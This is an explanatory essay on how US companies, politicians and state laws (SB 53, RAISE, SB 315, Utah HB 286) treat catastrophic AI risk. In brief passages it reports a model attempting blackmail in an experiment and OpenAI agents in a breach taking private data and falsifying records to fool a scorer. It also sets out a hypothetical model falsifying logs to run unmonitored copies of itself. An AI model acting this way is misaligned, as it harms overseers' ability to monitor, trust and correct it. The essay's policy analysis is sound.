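In the moral debate, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. They also tended to place responsibility for the hard choices on someone else. Many blamed biased systems on the data, and even a senior policy specialist saw his role as informing the people who would decide. Some combined several complaints into one. Deepak, a data scientist, compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought India's cotton cheaply, sold it back as cloth and ruined the local textile industry.

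The study shows the range of descriptions better than it shows how common each one is. Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn, and one researcher coded all the interviews. Their computer model's topics include "Vacuums" and "Chips", which are subjects rather than frames in Entman's sense, because they contain no moral judgement or remedy. The interviews took place before AI agents had caused any serious incidents.

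Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning can backfire when people remember only half of it. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation, investors may remember only that it is coming. Altman, for example, has said that Yudkowsky, who wanted to prevent dangerous AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The study didn't measure how often warnings backfire in this way.

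### Are companies' warnings evidence of danger?

A company might have a commercial reason to issue warnings if they can attract investors. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, published in January 2026, partly as a "positioning statement". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

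A company's warning about AI is evidence of danger only if the company would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects a company to issue warnings 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, since warnings also bring publicity. A warning should then raise her estimate only to about 27%. If the company instead did something costly, which she would expect 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't, her estimate should rise to about 71%.

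So far, the companies' sacrifices have been modest. Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, given concerns about safety. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that his finance chief had already told staff to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest, so he gave up very little. OpenAI's pause of a little over two weeks in training its best model was probably a bigger sacrifice, though it came after a security failure that the company could hardly ignore. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning about AI, made a clearer personal sacrifice. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

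It also matters whether a company's proposed remedy would hurt the company. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on rivals that copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale, which would help its business. Its interest in a slowdown is harder to judge. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, but it could also let competitors catch up if the limits applied only to the most advanced models. Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective because the government can punish banks, while Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have no such power behind them. In his follow-up essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. Such a law would be a much better test of his sincerity, especially if Anthropic kept supporting it once the limit began to cost the company money.

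Sincere people can still be wrong, so outsiders also need evidence they can check. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is better evidence than any executive's essay because the investigators examined what OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic's share sale may provide another check. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially filed a draft prospectus with US regulators. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the dangers described in the final version will be worth comparing with those in Amodei's essays.

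## How do American politicians talk about superintelligence?

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, read Sam Altman one of Altman's old warnings, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. By the end of 2026, one senator was trying to ban superintelligence, and the president had ordered federal agencies to use the term for all AI.

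### The June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The chairman described AI as central to a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, then spoke about a stroke patient who could speak again thanks to AI and a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents. He also showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and finally played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines.

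Krishnamoorthi told the committee that those machines were a form of AGI and that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He also said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe", and promised a bill called the AGI Safety Act.

One opening statement presented AI as a source of miracles, a danger to children, a weapon in the contest with China and a threat to human survival. These descriptions don't all support the same policy. If machines could escape control as they do in the film, building them first would do little to protect Americans. Krishnamoorthi seemed to accept this, since he wanted the same safety rule for both countries, but Congress can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China.

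Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar competition for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to compete hard in it. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. In his prepared text, he wrote more bluntly that this race "cannot be won – only survived". He recommended a classified programme to test for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing.

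This distinction is hard to apply because both races use the same chips, companies and models. A developer can't easily speed up in one and hold back in the other unless somebody can define the boundary between them.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, had been learning about AI systems that might soon do their own research and development, and he asked what "red line" China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors. Jack Clark of Anthropic added that his company's model had attempted blackmail in an experiment, and that nobody would want an AI that occasionally did that to design the next one. The danger they described would be just as real in an American laboratory as in a Chinese one. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race.

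Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers. Winning the AI race may not be enough to keep a country safe, because an accident in the losing country could still harm the winner.

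Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", but he then worried that too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars, and that safe AI would sell well too. His argument is more convincing for faults that hurt the customer than for loss of control, where most of the people harmed might never have bought the product.

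Politicians can also use fear of superintelligence to argue for policies that have little to do with safety. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He used this argument to defend tax credits for clean energy, because AI needs electricity and China was adding generating capacity eight times as fast as the United States.

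The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that such a hearing would have been unthinkable months earlier, and that this wave of interest was more durable than the one in spring 2023. The questions were better informed than Blumenthal's suggestion about jobs. But of the 14 members who spoke, only Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Torres and Neal Dunn of Florida used the words "AGI" or "superintelligence". The committee was also always likely to talk about a race, because it exists to study China.

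### How many members take AGI seriously?

One person's informal study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on China. The study compared those scores with a separate measure of each member's ideology.

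The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no clear party split. Members of both parties talked a lot about China, but the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China. The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats.

The write-up names 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. According to its labels, Sanders and nine of the Democrats were at least somewhat worried about safety, as were at most four of the Republicans. The other six Republicans and the remaining Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, were mostly concerned about losing to China.

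Similar worries about AI can lead politicians to different conclusions. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", but he thought it was too late to go back and the remaining question was who would win.

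The survey is a rough guide at best. One machine collected the statements and another scored them, and the author, who checked only some of the results, calls the scores noisy, so small differences between the parties could be errors. A member with no quotations may have strong views but not have published them. The threshold for taking AGI seriously also looks low in places. The survey quotes Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, saying only that AI is likely to be among the century's most consequential technological changes, and someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology could agree.

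The survey isn't independent of the June hearing, since its quotations from Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda come from there. It also predates the incidents of summer 2026, so its figures can't show what Congress thinks now.

### The April 2026 roundtable

Some members of Congress had become more openly frightened even before that summer. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members voicing very different fears. Anthropic had recently said it would limit access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and many members were openly worried about it.

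Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, accepted that AI was "not going anywhere", but asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" by racing ahead. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious research on AI safety.

Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for what AI would do to members' constituents. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases and help the economy, but he didn't trust Congress to set sensible limits. He imagined looking back in ten years to find that "the house is on fire". Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

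Most of these fears were not about superintelligence. Members also raised fake pornography, government workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's electricity use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had a different concern about obedience. He worried that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. People could say they were worried about control whether they wanted military AI to follow every order or to refuse bad ones. The roundtable is stronger evidence that AI made members anxious than that they agreed on what to do about it.

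### After the Hugging Face breach

The breach in July 2026 and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September forced politicians to be more specific. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "China will overlap us", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had earlier said there should be "rules and guardrails" but called slowing AI an "impossible endeavor". Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, mentioned both AI's benefits and catastrophic damage in one statement, and asked Cruz to hold a hearing with AI executives.

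Others in Trump's circle questioned why companies were asking for regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* interprets this as a concern that large firms wanted better terms than their competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He pointed out that they could face huge product-liability claims after a damaging cyberattack.

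Sacks has a point about a danger confined to one company's product, but his advice doesn't address the competition between companies, which was why executives wanted the government involved. Distrust of AI companies has also led politicians to different positions on regulation. It made Vance wary of the rules the companies proposed, while it has made Sanders want much stricter ones.

### Trump's "super intelligence"

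In a July 2025 speech, President Trump said AI would determine much about "the future of civilization itself". He also said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it (Los Angeles Times, *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say*, 2025).

In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed warnings that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity as a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that only China was happy about it. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) notes that AI had become a political liability before November's midterm elections, as many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education.

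Trump also wants to rename AI. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as “super intelligence”* that he polled his followers on social media, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one of the votes. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that American documents would use "super intelligence" instead. He said the technology would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and promised, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

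The speech was less one-sided than that line suggests. *Trump* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes a longer passage in which he said "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department and other agencies could "rein things in if we have to". His position seems to be that existing law and a capable president can deal with problems as they arise. Prosecution may stop a company that is breaking the law, but it would be of little use after an engineered epidemic. A safeguard that depends on the president's intelligence would also fail if voters elected an unintelligent president.

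Trump calls the warnings about AI a hoax, but he also often repeats that "whoever wins AI, wins", which implies that AI could decide which country dominates the world. These views are compatible if people will easily keep control of the technology, but he hasn't explained why they would. His dismissal also doesn't answer Moran's question about systems that build their own successors.

Trump later signed a directive instructing the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to the directive, the new term better captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the term already has a technical meaning. Walker found it unclear whether Trump intended that meaning.

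The Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", could confuse the debate about regulation. Hindustan Times' *'Far bigger than internet'* reports that Trump defended the name on 29 September after unveiling a website that answers questions about government services. The administration calls the AI behind that website super intelligence, but a bill that Sanders had introduced six days earlier uses the word for something it would ban as too dangerous to build. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban chatbots.

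### The case for stopping

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop the AI race, which Trump wants to win. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. He also wants to go further than slowing down. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* quotes him as saying that someone racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal". In response to the objection that China would carry on, he has asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. This would depend on China agreeing and on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

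In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he spoke of threats to jobs, privacy, children and democracy, then said he worried even more about the future of the human race. He admitted that he was no expert and relied on people who were, including Geoffrey Hinton. According to Sanders, Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. Sanders also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, though these are evidence that AI is dangerous only if AI caused them.

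Sanders granted that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would rather be "safe than sorry". This argument is stronger than a confident prediction of disaster because it requires only a serious chance of one. But it leaves out the benefits that a long pause could delay, including some in scientific research and healthcare. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that Sanders himself sees value in AI for both.

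Other politicians worry about changes that AI could bring even if people kept control of it. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, fears that democracy could collapse under the "economic and the spiritual impacts of advanced AI". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, so Hawley is objecting to that goal as well as to the risk of an accident.

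Pete Buttigieg, the former transport secretary, wrote in June 2025 that "we are still underreacting on AI", as Transformer reports. He expected AI to change what it is like to be human as much as the Industrial Revolution did, "only much more quickly", and therefore worried about wealth, jobs and democracy. Trump makes almost the same comparison, but he sees the scale of the change as a reason not to "stifle" the industry.

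### Governors and state legislators

State politicians have joined the debate mainly to defend their right to regulate AI. In June 2025, as Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, argued against it in the *Washington Post*. Several Republican senators, including Hawley, also opposed it. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, has since kept the term "artificial intelligence" rather than adopt Trump's new name for it. The Illinois legislature passed a ban on therapy chatbots, which Krishnamoorthi cited to Congress as an example to follow.

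At the June 2025 hearing, members also connected the fear of powerful AI with the question of who should regulate it. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state laws would hold America back in competing with China. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that Congress was only now recognising the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention, and could learn from what the states tried. Clark wanted a federal framework, but he expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. Because that left so little time, he said, the country should keep the option of state action in case Congress did nothing.

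## What have the states done about catastrophic AI risk?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at preventing catastrophes involving the most capable AI models. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. None lets officials block a model for being too dangerous. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

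### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It initially covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm". The law firm Pillsbury's examples of critical harm include a biological weapon that causes mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million in damage.

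The AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, and that the attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people would use a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

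The point about small models is correct, but it justifies adding them to the law rather than leaving large ones out. His complaint about basic functions is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A model that suggests recipes can also answer questions about viruses, so its developer can't ensure it is safe by checking only the recipes.

### Disclosure instead of prohibition

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which put those ideas into law. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill a "weaker sequel".

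SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, so Newsom's objection about small models applies equally to the law he signed. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

California's bill sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the state legislature. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't.

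Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. It must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it stops people from stealing its unreleased models. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

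Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This could be the most useful part of the law if AI speeds up AI research, because a company might then use a very capable model for months before the public knew it existed. However, the summaries are confidential, and the company can choose a different "reasonable schedule".

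### New York's late changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that it would have banned developers from releasing models they themselves judged to carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

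Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with California's wording, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the definition of a large developer is now based on revenue rather than computing.

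New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law.

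### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to requiring independent verification.

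Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes and report on whether the developer had substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls were. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

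The conduct of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis may make people worry about letting companies choose their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee. Two California bills addressed who should do this kind of work. As first written in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to join a public register.

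The table compares the three laws. The Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, which matches Latham & Watkins's (2026) summary of the signed act on audits, penalties and dates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
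| Catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| What large developers must publish | Safety framework, plus a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
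| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

### What a developer would owe after an incident

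Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue has trained a model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs during ordinary programming work so that it could run copies of itself unmonitored. No one has been hurt, but the engineers conclude that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. All three laws count this as a "critical safety incident" because the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour.

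The company must report to New York's new office, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. It has until 16 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the engineers also found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

The company wouldn't have to tell the public about the incident. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined figures once a year. Illinois's first such report isn't due until January 2029. The company's next confidential summaries of internal risks would presumably cover the incident too. If the company rewrote its framework in response, California and New York would give it 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

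If the company told no one, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a combined maximum of $3 million. A company with annual revenue of $600 million takes in that much in less than two days. The fines are more likely to deter companies through embarrassment than through cost.

The example also depends on the logs. If thieves had instead copied the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the clause on stolen weights would not apply unless the theft had led to death or injury. Under all three laws, a foreign government could steal a frontier model without triggering that clause.

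It is also unclear whether SB 53, which was in force at the time, required the Hugging Face breach to be reported. OpenAI's agents took private data but apparently injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception might apply. Some agents worked on falsifying records, but this was during a test and mainly to fool an automatic scorer. Lawyers could argue about whether that "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. The law's reporting threshold is probably too high if it leaves a case like this in doubt.

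### Which dangers did lawmakers have in mind?

The statutes describe specific disasters. SB 53's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", but the law does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. It also cites AI's potential in medicine and wildfire forecasting. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker used language that would also fit a law on self-driving cars. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he called his state a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

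These laws list three things a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. Only the third, loss of control, also appears in warnings about the end of civilisation. Each of the three counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A bad factory explosion can do that much harm, so a legislator could vote for SB 53 without believing that AI will transform civilisation. This probably made the bill easier to pass.

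The low threshold is also useful in practice, because a company that looks for ways its model might kill 50 people will find many of the ways it might kill millions. But the single-incident requirement excludes slower changes, however large they become.

### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google, combined catastrophic risk with child safety. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* says his bill, HB 286, was meant to guard against the "most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence". When he defended it on the House floor, he told the story of a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Fiefia said the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition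 from the White House* (2026).

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large developers to publish a safety plan much like California's. Those running chatbots with at least a million monthly users, some of them likely to be minors, would also have needed a child protection plan. Companies would have had 15 days to report incidents. The maximum fines would have been the same as in New York.

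In some ways the bill was stronger than the laws that passed. It counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. It also counted a loss of control that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which would have made it harder to argue that something like the Hugging Face breach needn't be reported. The bill protected any employee who reported a danger. California's new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though its older whistleblower law still covers others, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

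A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 on 27 January 2026. On 12 February the White House sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it calls "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but doesn't say why. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) cites a source who said that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and hadn't offered any changes that would make it acceptable.

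The bill never received a final vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Utah Senate, but the legislative record in BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that it never left the House, which filed it on 6 March among the bills not passed.

The White House memo can't have caused the House to set the bill aside, because the log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates that decision to 5 February, a week before the memo's date. Utah Public Radio's account instead puts the memo a few days before the decision. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, also blamed the memo, which she said created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The memo could still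 explain why the House never took the bill up again, and the private conversations may have begun in time to influence the original decision. The Speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns.

Adding child safety provisions didn't save HB 286, even though President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety (Deseret News, 2026). Utah News Dispatch reports that a separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing while HB 286 was stuck. This suggests that the White House objected to HB 286's rules for frontier developers, but its one-sentence objection is too brief to confirm it.

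The law firm Mintz (2026) quotes a joint letter in which other Republican state lawmakers said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressuring Utah and other states to abandon such bills. Despite the pressure, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What can transparency laws do?

Before these laws, a company could publish a safety framework and ignore it. Large developers in California now risk a fine for doing so, or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This makes their public promises somewhat more believable, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

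The company still decides what to promise in its framework. If it commits to monitoring every test in which a model uses tools, one unmonitored test is a violation, but if it promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the attorney general will find a violation much harder to prove. The laws may therefore encourage companies to make vague promises, at least until regulators, journalists or competitors complain.

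Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's auditors should make violations easier to detect. They could catch a gap like OpenAI's unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face breach, if the company had promised to monitor them. But the auditors check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, so a developer with a poor framework could pass every year.

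Reporting deadlines do little against a fast-moving accident, because they start only when the developer learns about it. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's eight-day delay in July. Reports are more useful for spotting patterns. If three companies told New York in the same month that their models had falsified logs, officials could warn other developers, but the act would give them no power to make anyone stop.

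The laws should at least make large developers check whether their models have abilities that could help someone carry out biological or cyber attacks, and explain what they did about them. They don't cover small, specialised models, which was Newsom's original worry.

The three state laws offer even less protection against a seizure of power. All three exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't cover a president who lawfully replaced soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Illinois's auditors would look for secret loyalties in a model only if the company's framework covered them. The laws don't cover a gradual loss of human influence at all, because it would never produce the single incident they require.

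## How has Washington tried to override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but in 2025 it dropped two proposals to do so. President Trump then turned to tools that don't require a vote in Congress: lawsuits, conditions on federal grants, and statements by federal agencies.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes if opponents try to block them. But the Senate's Byrd Rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws has almost nothing to do with either.

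Ted Cruz, whose committee handled the provision, therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund (Neenan, 2025). According to Reason, text that his committee released on 5 June would have let the government withhold $500 million of new BEAD money, intended for AI infrastructure, from states that regulated AI during the ten years. The Senate parliamentarian concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule.

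In theory, a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money, but senators disagreed about how much money that was. The new $500 million was only about 1% of the programme, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that later wording held all $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. If she was right, a rural state that badly needed the grants would have found it much harder than California to give them up.

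The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and privacy, while Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Others pointed out that no comprehensive federal AI law would replace the state ones, according to Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, and none of these objections was about catastrophic risk.

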